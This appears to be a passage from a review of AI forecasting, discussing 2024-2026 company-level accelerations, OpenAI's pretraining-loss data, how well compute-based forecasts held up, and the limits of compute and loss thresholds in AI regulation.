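The acceleration of 2024 looks less industry-wide when the companies are considered separately. In late 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had started improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's had not. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, and the industry's best score came from whichever was ahead at the time. He suspected that Anthropic had simply got large-scale reinforcement learning working a year after OpenAI, while others credited AI agents that help with the research.

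In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its main models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private code. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better by this measure than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and about fourteen months at the new one.

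gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When its researchers solved the problem, two years of improvements arrived at once, along with computers that the company already had and could now put to use. If this is right, it is a small example of what McCarthy had in mind. OpenAI had enough hardware for better models well before it knew how to use it, and nobody watching its purchases of chips could have told when that would change. The pattern might also be partly an artefact, since Toby Ord raised this concern and OpenAI had only a small amount of private code to measure with.

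Capability did not follow loss closely in 2026 either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while broader indices of capability did not. METR suggests this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no break. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and the company credited more compute and organisational investment. A compute forecaster would hope for this result, but Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said a month later that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains. An industry average hides these differences between companies,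 and a forecast of when the first company will reach some capability depends on them.

### A steady trend, or a missing factor

Astral Codex Ten judges the compute forecasts largely successful. Deep learning kept improving with compute, and no new paradigm replaced it. The post counts only two breaks in the trends: the growth in the size of training runs from around 2010 and the growth in time horizons from around 2024. It considers reasoning models too small a change to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had predicted. It credits him with a more general argument, that AI would arrive before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better. A forecaster in 2020 who had Cotra's model and the right rate of algorithmic progress would have surprised everyone with a date close to current forecasts.

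The same record arguably also supports the sceptics. Cotra predicted the hardware of 2025 almost perfectly, but her date still proved unreliable. It depended on a quantity that hardware trends don't show, which she could estimate only from one image-recognition task. Yudkowsky had criticised this input.

Whether the trend held also depends partly on how researchers classify progress. If someone invents a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of a hundred, researchers count it afterward as algorithmic progress, and effective compute still appears to follow a smooth curve. Reasoning models roughly doubled the pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, and the same data could be described as a new paradigm or as unusually fast algorithmic progress. The absence of a sharper break is still informative, because a radically new method could have made training compute irrelevant, and none has.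 Compute remains, in Kaplan's words, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The sceptical reading seems closer to the truth for forecasts based on hardware alone, but Cotra's framework has held up surprisingly well for forecasters who measure how quickly methods improve and update their estimates each year.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some policymakers want to regulate capable models before anyone has built or tested them, so they have used training compute as a stand-in for capability. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, though the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's 2025 law on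 frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later training.

A threshold is easy to check and applies before release, but it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A capability that took $10^{26}$ FLOP with 2023 methods would take about $4 \times 10^{24}$ three years later if methods improved threefold a year, and about $5 \times 10^{23}$ if they improved sixfold. Both figures are below even the EU's threshold.

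backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning, and calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If developers can build dangerous models on small clusters, inspectors would have to monitor far more clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement doesn't cover all of the models and that the strongest ones probably used more. So a compute threshold may still catch the best model of a given year while missing others that would have been the best a year earlier.

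Pachocki (2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing shared limits on loss and other measurements instead. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better pretraining methods, but loss per token also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. A total loss of 100 on a passage is 1.0 per token if the passage is divided into 100 tokens, and 0.77 if it is divided into 130. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) warned that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any common limit than they are. Kaplan worried that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous, and preferred to combine several measures.

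Whichever number regulators choose, they also need to know what a model at that level can do. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but wrote that he did not know what they would be and that developers might not be testing for them yet.
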